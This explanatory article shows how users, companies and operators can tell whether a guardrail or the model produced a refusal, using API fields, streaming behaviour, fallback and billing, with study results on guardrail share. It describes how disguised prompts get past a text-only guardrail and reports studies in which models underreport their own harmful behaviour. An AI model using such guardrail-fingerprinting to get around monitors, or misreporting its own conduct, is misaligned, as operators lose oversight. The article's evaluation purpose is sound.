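# How to tell from an AI system's behaviour that a guardrail has activated

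## What is a guardrail, and what can happen when one activates?

Companies that offer an AI system to the public usually add guardrails around the language model, the program that writes the replies. A guardrail is a separate piece of software that inspects users' requests or the model's replies and can block, redirect or alter them. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, documentation from Amazon Web Services, lists uses such as a banking application that blocks requests for illegal investment advice and a call-centre tool that removes personal details from summaries of customers' calls.

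The main model can also refuse a request itself because its developer trained it to, which is called a model refusal. A user who reads "I can't help with that" often can't tell from the wording whether it came from the model or a guardrail. To find out, they have to look at other evidence, such as error codes, response times, or whether the same sentence keeps coming back.

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) expresses the separation between model and guardrail as a formula. The main model *M* receives a prompt *x* and produces a reply *y*. The guardrail *G* then processes that reply, and the user receives *y′* = *G*(*y*). In the commercial filters the paper describes, *G* computes a risk score for *y*, returns *y* unchanged if the score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise returns nothing.

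Their formula places the guardrail only after the model, but many deployed systems also check the request. Microsoft lists four points at which its guardrails can act. They can check the user's input and the final output. In agents, which are systems where the model takes actions by calling software tools, they can also check what the agent is about to send to a tool and what the tool sends back. An activation is any intervention by a guardrail at one of these points, and a block is an activation that withholds the answer.

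### One request from start to finish

*Content filtering*, Microsoft's 2024 documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, includes a harmless request that shows the stages well, in which a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude".

Classifiers, small models that sort text into categories, first check the prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They rate it safe in all four categories, so it goes on to the main model. The model starts to write out the song, and the service streams the words to the user as the model writes them. Meanwhile, another classifier compares the output with known copyrighted text. It finds a match, and the stream stops. The user receives part of the song, and the text contains no refusal.

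A different model, trained by its developer not to reproduce song lyrics, might never have started writing them. It could have said that it can't give the full text and offered to describe the song instead. It would generate that reply word by word, as it does all its text, with no other component involved. The user doesn't get the lyrics in either case, but a guardrail activates only in the first.

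How much of the song the user sees depends partly on a setting. In Microsoft's default mode, the service holds back each chunk of text until the filter has checked it. Customers with approval could instead choose an asynchronous mode, in which the text appears at once and the filter's signal may come up to about 1,000 characters after the offending passage. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same choice. Checking first adds some delay to every chunk, while checking in the background adds none but may let unsuitable text appear before the scan finishes. The same guardrail, with the same result, can therefore produce either a delayed stream that arrives in chunks or a smooth one that stops partway. If a system doesn't stream, the check runs after generation and the user sees only the result of the check.

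A request ends sooner if the guardrail blocks it at the input. On Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, the guardrail checks the prompt against all of the customer's policies in parallel. If it intervenes, the service returns a message that the customer wrote in advance. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the customer then pays for the guardrail's check but not for the model. If the guardrail blocks the reply instead, the user still gets no answer, but the customer pays for the model too.

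An intact answer is weak evidence that a guardrail checked and approved it. In the 2024 version of Azure's service, a request still went through if the filter was down or too slow. Microsoft also warns that an agent's guardrail fully overrides the one on its underlying model, so if the agent's guardrail has no control for violence in tool calls, those calls aren't scanned for violence, whatever the model's own settings are. Conversely, a guardrail can reject a request without judging its content. The production guardrail in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) rejects requests that exceed its context limit (the amount of text it can read at once), so a tester who sent it very long prompts could mistake a limit on length for a judgement on content.

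### What an activation looks like from outside

The outcomes below differ a great deal in how much they give away.

- An error code. Azure's service answered a flagged prompt with HTTP 400, the web's standard code for a bad request. Someone calling the service directly notices a failed call where a reply should be. Someone using an app sees whatever the app's maker wrote for errors.
- A canned reply, a fixed text that the guardrail sends in place of the model's answer. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, call this "hard gating". An observer could notice identical wording in response to unrelated requests.
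- An empty reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the developer's documentation for its Claude models, describes declined requests that come back with the ordinary code for success and no content. The observer sees an exchange that worked and contains nothing.
- A stream cut short, as with "Hey Jude". The text breaks off, perhaps in the middle of a line. Classifiers have been able to interrupt Claude's streams in this way since the Claude 4 models, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. A reply that hits its maximum length also breaks off, so the break alone settles little.
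- Fallback, in which the system passes a flagged request to another model, usually a less capable one. An observer could notice a different model name, a longer wait for the first words (the wait includes the declined attempt) or a weaker answer.
- An answer altered without notice. If the system changes the answer or the model and doesn't tell the user, the activation is a silent intervention. A single exchange may show nothing odd, and an observer would have to compare many answers.

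Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic's system can send later turns to the substitute model for about an hour without trying the original one. This is easy to misread, because the weaker model may answer a harmless follow-up question that didn't trigger a guardrail.

Some alterations by a guardrail are easier to notice than others. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* includes masking, which replaces personal details with visible tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}. The "soft gating" that Huang and colleagues propose is much harder to notice. Their guardrail labels the request, writes a short explanation of the concern and puts this advice in front of the user's prompt, without ever blocking the request. The main model then answers the longer prompt. The guardrail also does this for some harmless requests, for instance to warn the model that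 a question is full of typing errors. The extra delay in their tests was between 2 and 10 percent. If the model then refuses, the refusal is hard to class as strictly the guardrail's or the model's, because the model wrote it but the guardrail's advice may have prompted it.

Guardrails can also flag content without acting on it. AWS calls this detect mode, and Microsoft has a similar annotate-only option for models. Because the exchange goes ahead unchanged, flagging alone does not count as an activation here, and a user cannot see the flag in the reply.

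An activation also doesn't show that the request was dangerous. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and the question triggered a downgrade to another model, as he recounts in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer. Some guardrails often misclassify harmless content as harmful. When Huang and colleagues tested several openly available guardrails, Llama Guard 3 correctly classified only 57 percent of the harmless items, compared with 92 percent for WildGuard.

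### What counts as behaviour

Behaviour here means everything observable about an exchange except the meaning of the reply. Each observable feature is a behavioural signal. Examples are the status code, the time to the first word, the length of the reply and the name of the model that answered. A fingerprint is a combination of signals that identifies one guardrail's blocks in one system.

Repeated wording belongs on the list because it shows up across many exchanges. One apology proves little, but the same sentence in reply to forty unrelated requests, identical down to the punctuation, is a pattern that an observer could detect without understanding the language. A drop in the share of correct answers to a fixed set of test questions counts for the same reason. Someone has to read each answer to mark it, but the evidence is the change across the whole set.

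Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, used the strictest test for repetition, counting a reply as a guardrail's block only if it matched the guardrail's fixed text exactly. A looser comparison would also have counted refusals that the model had worded similarly. They knew the text because they ran the guardrail themselves, but someone outside the system has to discover it first.

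### Who is looking, and why they care

Users and outside testers have black-box access, which means they can send requests and observe responses but can't see the system's code, logs or model weights (the numbers that training produces). Users mostly have practical reasons to know whether a guardrail has activated. A student who knows that an oversensitive filter blocked a biology question can reword it or try another service, and needn't conclude that the model is unable to answer. Testers may want to check whether a developer runs the guardrail it claims to run. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) considers a developer who claims to run a public guardrail around a private agent but skips it or runs a modified version. Users still receive a response, and can't tell from it alone whether the guardrail ran.

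A company that builds its product on a provider's model can see more than the product's users can. It receives the raw response, including whatever fields the provider reports, and it can often change settings and watch what happens. In *Why does the chat completion API response stop early* (Eley, 2024), a developer describes streamed answers that stopped short, although each carried the value that normally means the model has finished. This happened only when he added a custom filter in asynchronous mode, and the answers came back complete in the default mode. The problem appeared only when the model was drawing on his own data, so the filter may not have been the whole cause, but an ordinary user of his product couldn't have traced the problem even that far.

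The company needs to know whether a filter or the model itself declined a request, because the remedies differ. If a filter is blocking legitimate content, Microsoft suggests trying other severity thresholds. Changing them would not fix a refusal by the model, so the company would have to rewrite its instructions to the model or choose another one. Automatic retries also depend on what declined the request. On Anthropic's platform, only a decline by a safety classifier triggers the fallback, so a refusal in the model's own words is not retried.

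The operator, who runs the system and holds its logs, can usually look up which component acted. (A company that configures its own guardrail on a rented model is partly in this position.) The operator wants to know whether the guardrail is useful, and the total number of refusals is a poor guide to that. Zhang and colleagues sent a model 100 harmful requests written as text in images, and repeated the test with different guardrails in front of the model. With a guardrail that could read images, the system refused all 100 requests, and the guardrail produced 99 of those refusals. With one that could read only text, the system still refused 91, but the guardrail produced none of the refusals. The guardrail share, which is the fraction of refusals that came from the guardrail, was 99 percent in the first system and zero in the second, although both looked safe from their total refusals.

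Even with logs, an operator may know that a block happened but not whether it was right, because privacy rules may forbid staff to read what users wrote and sometimes forbid other models to process it. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner and Akpinar (2026) tried to estimate the correctness of guardrails' decisions under such rules. Their best methods improved accuracy by up to 25 percentage points, but the results varied sharply between guardrails and between test datasets.

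### How to score a method of detection

Suppose a tester has a method for deciding, from behaviour alone, whether a guardrail or the model produced a refusal. To score the method, the tester needs refusals whose source is known. The counts in this table are invented.

| Tester's verdict | Guardrail really blocked | Model really refused | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Guardrail" | 60 | 10 | 70 |
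| "Model" | 20 | 110 | 130 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The 10 refusals that the tester wrongly attributed to the guardrail are false alarms. The 20 blocks that the tester mistook for model refusals are missed detections.

Precision is the fraction of "guardrail" verdicts that are correct, here 60 out of 70, or 86 percent. Recall is the fraction of real blocks that the method finds, here 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.80. When precision and recall differ, F1 is closer to the lower of the two than their plain average is. For example, a tester who answered "guardrail" every time would have a recall of 100 percent but a precision of only 40 percent. The plain average would be 0.70, while F1 would be 0.57.

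Precision also depends on how common blocks are. In a system where only 8 of 200 refusals are blocks, the same method still finds three quarters of the blocks (6) and still mislabels one in twelve model refusals (16 of 192). Only 6 of its 22 "guardrail" verdicts are correct, so precision falls from 86 to 27 percent. Anyone publishing an accuracy figure therefore needs to include the mix of cases it was measured on.

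Researchers also use precision and recall to measure whether a guardrail stopped the right content. This is different from measuring whether a tester can detect blocks, because a tester can correctly detect a block that the guardrail should not have made. In *Persona Guardrail*, the baseline version made 747 correct and 37 mistaken blocks over 2,000 conversation turns and let through 249 turns that it should have stopped, which gives a precision of 95 percent and a recall of 75 percent. A version that combined an allowlist with a blocklist missed 20, which raised recall to 98 percent, but it made 82 mistaken blocks, which lowered precision to 92 percent.

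## Why does a refusal's text not show what produced it?

A guardrail and the main model can produce the same refusal. When a bank's chatbot answers a customer's question about a medicine with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," someone at the bank may have typed that sentence into a settings page months ago, as the text to show whenever the guardrail blocks something. Or the main model may have just written it, because its developer trained it on examples of polite refusals. The status code may be the same too, since a guardrail can send its canned reply with the usual success code.

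The wording sometimes contains a clue. A prewritten refusal can't respond to the details of a request, so a refusal that addresses those details and offers a sensible alternative probably came from a language model. This is usually the main model, though some guardrails are also language models. A short, generic refusal is much less informative, because it could be prewritten or written by a model.

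### Counting the two kinds of refusal

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues knew the source of every refusal. They used InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, two models whose weights anyone can download, and hosted both themselves, which ruled out a provider's hidden filter. They put WildGuard, a guardrail that processes only text, in front of each model and sent 100 harmful prompts in each condition. If WildGuard classified a prompt as unsafe, the system returned a fixed refusal and never called the model. Otherwise, the model received the prompt unchanged.

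With this design, one prompt can't produce both a block and a model refusal, so the two counts never overlap. The researchers found the blocks by searching for the fixed text. For the model refusals, they had another language model, GPT-5 mini, read the remaining replies, and a second reading of the same replies gave a count within one point of the first. The guardrail share is then:

share = guardrail blocks ÷ (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

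In one condition, the harmful prompts were worded to disguise their intent, and WildGuard read them exactly as the attacker had sent them. WildGuard blocked 28 of the 100 prompts and passed the other 72 to the model, InternVL3, which refused 34 of them. WildGuard therefore produced 28 of the 62 refusals, or 45 percent. Crediting it with all 62 would overestimate its contribution by more than a factor of two. The model's 34 refusals also include 13 responses that declined and then partly answered anyway, so "refusal" describes those only loosely.

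Zhang and colleagues repeated this with a second disguise and with the other model, and then changed what WildGuard received.

| What WildGuard received | Blocks per 100 prompts | Model refusals | Guardrail share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Content in a form it doesn't read | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

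In the first row, WildGuard couldn't read the harmful content in the form it received, so it let everything through and the model produced every refusal. It also let through all 200 harmless requests that the researchers sent in the same form, so its decision didn't depend on the content. The earlier pair of systems, with guardrail shares of 99 percent and zero, received content of this kind too, and only the guardrail with the 99 percent share could read it.

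The 99 percent in the last row is an artefact of the evaluation. The researchers deliberately gave WildGuard the original requests, while the model received the disguised versions. WildGuard recognised almost all of the originals, so only two prompts in each hundred reached the model, and the model's own refusals fell to about one in a hundred. A deployed guardrail could never check the originals, since the attacker sends it only the disguised text.

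Evaluators can create this condition by accident. The test software that Zhang and colleagues started from used a single field for both the request an attacker sends and the underlying request. They also read the code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. Some of that code would make the same mix-up easy, but they found no published result that the mix-up had inflated.

Zhang and colleagues chose the analysis after collecting the first data, which is usually a reason for some suspicion. They then registered their predictions and tested them on 20 new conditions, where the predictions held, and an independent second collection gave almost the same counts. The experiment covers only one guardrail and two fairly small models, so the exact percentages probably won't transfer to other systems. But the finding that the share can vary from 0 to 99 percent with the same guardrail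 and the same models doesn't depend on those exact percentages.

Refusals from hosted models are harder to attribute because the provider may run its own filter. When the same researchers sent prompts with one of the disguises to Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's service, the provider's filter returned empty replies to between 82 and 93 percent of them. Their scoring counted an empty reply as a refusal, so a share calculation would have wrongly attributed those replies to the model. An evaluator who adds a guardrail to a hosted model may therefore have three possible sources of refusals (the model, the added guardrail and the provider's filter), but the calculation covers only the first two.

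### The share doesn't measure harm prevented

Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that the share divides up a system's refusals and does not measure the harm prevented. This is because the guardrail acts before the model, so the share counts every request that both would have refused as the guardrail's refusal. Measuring what the guardrail adds requires removing it, sending the same requests again and counting the harmful answers.

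Zhang and colleagues made that comparison too. These are their results for WildGuard, with 100 prompts in each row and one of the two disguises:

| Model | Requests | Guardrail share | Harmful answers without WildGuard | Harmful answers with WildGuard |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL3 | plain | 100% | 5 | 0 |
| Pixtral | plain | 100% | 45 | 0 |
| InternVL3 | disguised | 45% | 57 | 48 |
| Pixtral | disguised | 44% | 60 | 44 |

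In the first two rows, WildGuard blocked all 100 requests and its share was 100 percent, but it prevented 5 harmful answers on InternVL3 and 45 on Pixtral. Without a guardrail, InternVL3 already refused 96 of the plain requests, which left few harmful answers to prevent, while Pixtral refused only 14. A higher share can even accompany a smaller drop in harmful answers. On InternVL3, harmful answers fell by 9 at a share of 45 percent and by 5 at 100 percent, though with 100 prompts neither drop is statistically significant.

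The same goes for the guardrail that produced 99 of the 100 refusals in the earlier pair of systems. It prevented 8 harmful answers on InternVL3 and 58 on Pixtral, though the number of blocks was nearly identical.

Independent evidence supports making this comparison. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven monitors and found that each caught requests the model would refuse anyway 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as requests the model would answer.

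Comparing results with and without the guardrail can also mislead, because a model's behaviour varies between runs. Zhang and colleagues tested 18 conditions on more than one day, and the percentage of harmful answers differed by up to 10 points between days, with a median difference of 2. Refusal counts can vary even more. For the content that WildGuard couldn't read, they counted 75 refusals by InternVL3 with no guardrail and 91 with WildGuard in place, although WildGuard blocked nothing and so can't have caused the difference. Harmful answers fell only from 8 to 7. It seems safer to compare harmful answers than refusals, and to be wary of differences under about 10 points.

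Guardrails need a separate test on harmless requests, because one that blocked everything would catch every harmful request. WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests and 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen for a benchmark because they look suspicious. Llama Guard 3 blocked only 1 of the ordinary requests and 10 of the suspicious-looking ones, but it missed 19 of the 100 plain harmful requests.

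Someone who runs the guardrail can make these comparisons easily, but a user can't, and may be tempted to ask the AI system what produced the refusal, since it might have that information.

### Can the user just ask the model?

A chatbot will usually answer if asked why it refused, and the answer will often sound reasonable. Its reliability depends on what information the model has about its own refusals. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested part of this by asking four models to predict their own refusals.

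The study used 300 requests, each in three wordings, on ten sensitive topics. They ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful. The model first predicted whether it would refuse each request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation that didn't include the prediction. An automated classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or an answer, counting partial refusals as refusals.

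Gondil's main measure is sensitivity, written d′, which comes from signal detection theory. Psychologists use it to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general habit of saying yes or no. Let *H* be the fraction of the model's actual refusals that it predicted, and *F* the fraction of the requests it actually answered for which it had wrongly predicted a refusal. Then:

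d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a fraction into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 98 percent about 2. A model that guesses at random has equal *H* and *F* and scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.51. Combined with the bias that Gondil reports, that score implies that the model correctly predicted about 98 or 99 percent of its refusals and wrongly predicted a refusal for about 9 percent of the requests it answered. GPT-5.2 scored 2.40, and its corresponding figures are about 85 and 8 percent.

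| Model | Sensitivity (d′) | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy where it usually answered | Accuracy where it usually refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |

Llama distinguished the two kinds of request quite well, with the second-highest sensitivity, but it had the lowest accuracy because it predicted refusal far too often.

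The last two columns cover requests near the boundary, which a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Sensitivity on these requests ranged from 0.5 to 2.1, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 on requests the model treated consistently. Both ranges are below the overall scores, which are raised by the easy contrast between plainly safe and plainly harmful requests. GPT-5.2's sensitivity fell the most, from 1.78 on requests it consistently answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered.

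Its 66 percent accuracy on that second group is about what it would get by always predicting an answer. With three wordings per request, "usually answered" means that the model refused one of the three, so always predicting an answer would be right about 67 percent of the time. Gondil argues, fairly, that this isn't simply a failure of self-knowledge, because inconsistent behaviour is harder for anyone to predict. But users are also most likely to be puzzled by a refusal, and to ask about it, when the request is near the boundary.

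The models' stated confidence helped in some cases. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating for 85 percent of requests and was right on 98.3 percent of those. But GPT-5.2 gave the top rating to 80 percent of its wrong predictions.

### Knowledge of itself, or of chatbots in general?

Gondil didn't ask any other model to make the same predictions, so a good score may not come from self-knowledge. Most people who have used a chatbot could guess that it will refuse to explain how to build a bomb and will answer a question about the history of explosives.

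In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 model configurations to predict their own rates of behaviours such as giving in to a user's pushback and cheating on tasks, and compared the predictions with the rates measured in nine evaluations. The correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is none, was 0.04 when the models were given only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions.

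When the researchers asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", the score was 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves scored higher still, at 0.35. So the models' knowledge seems to have been mostly about AI assistants as a group. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models reported less harmful behaviour than they did for a generic agent.

These evaluations make it hard to read Gondil's figures as evidence that a model has inside knowledge of its own refusals. They don't disprove the figures, because they didn't involve refusing harmful requests, and predicting a rate is a different task from predicting a single reply.

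Other research on introspection is divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a broad overview, reports mixed evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own inner states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable. It concludes that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models, but that this doesn't demonstrate any explicit awareness of their own processing.

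A model that correctly says "I refuse requests like that" may be recalling a stored fact about itself rather than observing its decision as it makes it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a similar possibility in an experiment where researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) to weigh the features of a choice by randomly set amounts. The models could later report those weights moderately well, with correlations of about 0.5. They couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were set at random. But the training may have stored a fact about each model's preferences, which the model then retrieved without observing its decisions.

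### What the model can't know about a filter

Even perfect introspection wouldn't show a model whether a guardrail had acted, because the guardrail operates outside the model. If the guardrail blocks the input, the main model never runs, so it has no process of its own to report on. If the guardrail blocks the output, the model may have written a full answer, but it receives no notice that the text was blocked.

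Suppose the user then asks "Why did you refuse?" If the application has kept the canned reply in the conversation history, the model treats it as its own earlier reply and can produce a plausible reason for a decision it never made. Models aren't reliable at noticing such insertions. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked directly, detected between 9 and 35 percent of inserted passages that went against its preferences. A polite refusal might be even harder to recognise as inserted, since the model could well have written it. If the application has left the canned reply out of the history, the model has no record of the refusal and has to guess why it happened.

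After a fallback, the model that answers "Did something switch you?" may be the substitute, which has no memory of the first model's attempt and may have no information that there was one.

However, a model can report a guardrail's involvement if that information is in its input, for instance in a note that the application adds to the conversation. Under the soft gating that Huang and colleagues propose, the guardrail's advice is in the prompt, so the model could in principle quote it. The user still has to trust that the system supplied this information and that the model repeated it correctly.

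Gondil's study can't fill this gap, because it didn't test a system with a known external filter. The classifier labelled each reply based on its text, so if a provider's guardrail had written some of the refusals, the study would have counted them as the model's own.

A model's predictions might still be useful indirectly. If a model predicts with high confidence that it would answer a question, and the system then refuses, the mismatch is some reason to suspect a guardrail. The strength of this evidence depends on the model. Sonnet 4 failed to predict only 3 of its own refusals in the whole study, whereas GPT-5.2 failed to predict 55, so with GPT-5.2 the mismatch would often occur because the model itself refused. The tester also has to quote the request to ask for a prediction, and a guardrail that checks inputs will check the quotation too. It may block the question about the request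 for the same reason that it blocked the request.

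## What do providers report when a guardrail activates?

A provider can know whether its own guardrail acted, and the large providers record at least some activations in their responses. Companies usually call a hosted model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The response is a set of labelled fields. One holds the text for the user, and others give the reason the reply ended, the model that wrote it and the amount of text the service processed.

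### A declined request at Anthropic

Every successful response from Claude includes a field called `stop_reason`, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists its possible values. The usual one is `end_turn`, which means the model finished normally. `max_tokens` means the reply reached its length limit, and `refusal` means Claude declined. Anyone who can read this field can tell why a reply breaks off in mid-sentence, but an ordinary user can't.

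A declined request returns the usual success code, HTTP 200. AWS, which also sells access to Claude, gives a complete example in *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*.

| Field | Value in the sample | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| `role` | "assistant" | Nothing about the author, since ordinary replies have the same label |
| `model` | Claude Fable 5 | Which model the customer requested, but not that it wrote anything |
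| `content` | empty | The customer received no text |
| `stop_reason` | "refusal" | The system declined the request |
| `category` | "cyber" | A cybersecurity classifier triggered |
| `explanation` | one sentence citing Anthropic's usage policy | Little beyond the category |
| `fallback_credit_token` | a code | The customer can claim a discount on a retry |
| `input_tokens` | 106 | The length of the request |
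| `output_tokens` | 1 | Unclear |

The category is the best evidence here, because Anthropic defines it as the policy area that triggered the classifier. It can be `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (help with developing competing AI models), `reasoning_extraction` (asking the model to write out its internal reasoning) or `general_harms`. It is empty when a refusal fits none of these. Ordinary security work can also trigger `cyber`.

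Empty content is much weaker evidence of a block. Claude sometimes returns an empty reply of two or three tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) with the value `end_turn`, typically after a tool has returned its results and the model treats its turn as complete. Counting every empty reply as a block would therefore produce false alarms.

The single output token is not enough to show that the model ran. Anthropic's own sample of a `cyber` refusal has 412 input tokens and 0 output tokens, and neither sample comes with an explanation of the difference. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, the classifiers for Fable 5 screened each prompt before the model received it.

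The explanations in the two samples also differ in wording, although the category is the same. Anthropic warns that this text isn't stable, so a tester shouldn't treat it as a fixed template.

When a classifier cuts a stream short, the customer receives some text, then an event near the end with `stop_reason` set to `refusal`. That field is still empty in the opening event, so a program that reads only that event misses the refusal. The partial text shows that the model ran, but no field shows whether the request or the reply triggered the classifier.

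Some checks on the input, including one for copyright, produce an HTTP 400 error instead. Anthropic also returns this code for programming mistakes, such as leaving out a tool's result, so the code alone is poor evidence of a guardrail and the observer has to read the error message as well.

### Can "refusal" also mean that the model refused?

Anthropic has published two different accounts of what it reports. Its current table of refusal types lists `refusal` for classifiers, 400 errors for failed input checks and ordinary text for refusals that the model writes itself. But *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's site, says that classifier blocks and model refusals both appear as `refusal`.

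A change in the system could explain the difference. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* still contained the three-way table and a note that future versions would extend `refusal` to every type. The current page replaces that note with a statement that the API "continues to consolidate" its handling of refusals around this value, but the table is unchanged. Anthropic's other pages don't resolve this. The text of one page attributes the value to safety classifiers, while its summary table attributes it to Claude. The sample code in *stop reasons* prints "The model declined this request" whenever the value appears.

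On either account, a refusal with a named category came from a classifier. A refusal with the value `refusal` and no category could be a classifier decision that fits none of the named areas or, if Bricken and colleagues are right, a refusal by the model.

A tester can keep these cases separate and report the share of refusals caused by guardrails as a range. Suppose that 100 refusals include 50 with a named category, 10 without one and 40 in ordinary text. Guardrails then caused between 50 and 60 percent of the refusals, provided that the customer hasn't added its own guardrail that writes refusals as text.

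In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, which runs agents for customers, a refused turn can have the stop reason `end_turn`, and the details that would identify the refusal can also be empty. Anthropic advises checking both fields and treating the turn as refused if either one contains "refusal".

### When another model answers

If the customer has enabled fallback, a declined request can still return what looks like an ordinary success. In Anthropic's sample, Fable 5 declines and Claude Opus 4.8 answers. The stop reason is `end_turn` and the refusal details are empty, so a program that searches only for `refusal` will miss the decline.

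The response still contains traces of the switch. The `model` field has changed to Opus 4.8. The content begins with a `fallback` block, which names both models and gives the refusal category. A list called `usage.iterations` records each attempt, with 535 input tokens and no output for Fable 5, then 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens for Opus 4.8. The main token totals cover only the second attempt.

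Some of these traces can be missing or misleading. When Anthropic's system sends a later turn straight to the substitute model, the response has no `fallback` block, because no model declined that turn. If a classifier interrupts a stream partway, the opening event has already named the original model, so a program that reads the model name from that event will record the wrong one. If the customer isn't streaming, the response leaves out whatever the first model had written, although the list of attempts still includes its tokens.

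Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend the list of attempts as the definitive check. The other markers are less dependable. For example, they wrote in their guide that a fallback before any output produces no event in the stream, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, a `fallback` block comes first in that case. The list of attempts identifies the fallback whichever description is correct.

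### Traces in the bill

Charges are weaker evidence, partly because the rules have changed. In June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for requests it refused before producing any output, or count them towards the customer's rate limit (the cap on how much a customer can send in a given period). It now counts all these requests towards the limit and charges for those in the `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` categories.

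The company says it charges for some categories of refusal, even when the refusal comes before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose these categories because, as of September 2026, it had measured few false positives in them. Under the current rules, a refusal before any output is free only if it is in `cyber` or `general_harms` or has no category. A charge therefore doesn't show that the user received an answer, and anyone checking old invoices has to apply the rules in force at the time.

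Retrying a refused request can also leave a trace in billing records. A model's cache holds text it has already processed, and reading from the cache costs less than writing to it. A customer who retries on another model can redeem a credit to avoid paying to build the cache twice. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the credit shifts tokens in the retry's record from cache writing to cache reading. Only someone who knows what the request would have cost without the credit can see this shift. There may be no shift even when the credit worked, for instance because the second model already had the text in its cache.

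### OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS

OpenAI reports interventions through several fields and errors. Its main response format includes a reason when a reply is incomplete, with separate values for filtered content (`content_filter`) and for reaching the length limit. Another field, `access_programs`, records which level of cybersecurity access applied to the response, such as "standard". This may help explain why two customers get different treatment, but it doesn't show that a guardrail activated.

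Other OpenAI signals depend on a customer's history. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to certain models if suspicious cybersecurity activity in a customer's traffic passes a threshold. Requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`. The whole organisation can lose access unless it gives each of its users a separate identifier.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a user receives an `identifier blocked` error on all later GPT-5 requests after a high-confidence violation. Under the same guidance, organisations that repeatedly send high-risk GPT-5 requests receive an error and a warning email, and lose access if they continue past a set period, usually seven days.

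After a tester has sent many harmful prompts, an error in response to a harmless one may result from the earlier prompts. It helps to repeat some harmless requests throughout the test and to stop if they begin to fail.

For users who may be breaking its rules, OpenAI can also hold back a streamed reply while it runs further checks. If the content doesn't pass, the stream never starts. A reply that passes arrives late but is otherwise normal, so an observer could detect the extra check only from the delay.

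OpenAI has also used model switching. In May 2026, its *Cyber Safety* described classifiers that sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI was still refining its notifications to users at the time.

Microsoft's reports are simpler. Under its *default safety policies*, Azure OpenAI returns an error when it blocks a prompt or a reply, and the error indicates which category triggered the filter. A stream that has already begun, as with "Hey Jude", is a special case because the server sends the HTTP status code before the text and can't change it afterwards.

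The table compares the main signals. The last column shows whether each signal alone distinguishes a check on the input from a check on the output.

| Provider | Signal | Names a category? | Separates input from output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `stop_reason` "refusal", with details | Yes, unless the category is empty | No, though partial text shows that the model had started |
| OpenAI | `content_filter` as the reason for an incomplete reply | No | No |
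| OpenAI | Error code `cyber_policy` | Yes, cybersecurity | No, it reflects the customer's traffic |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Error response | Yes | The category alone doesn't |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | The customer's prewritten message | Only if the customer includes it | The bill does, because a block at the input incurs no charge for the model |

The Bedrock row describes the guardrail that AWS customers configure themselves. Claude's classifiers on Bedrock are separate, and their refusals have the fields in the sample response above. A company that uses both could therefore receive two different signals through the same cloud service.

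### When the check itself fails

Azure's 2024 service let requests through when its filter was down or too slow. A customer who recorded only blocks would therefore have seen fewer of them during an outage and might have concluded that users were behaving better.

A record of completed checks would avoid that mistake. OpenAI offers something close to one. If a customer requests moderated completions, the response includes moderation results for both the input and the output. Missing results would be a reason to investigate, unlike the mere absence of an error.

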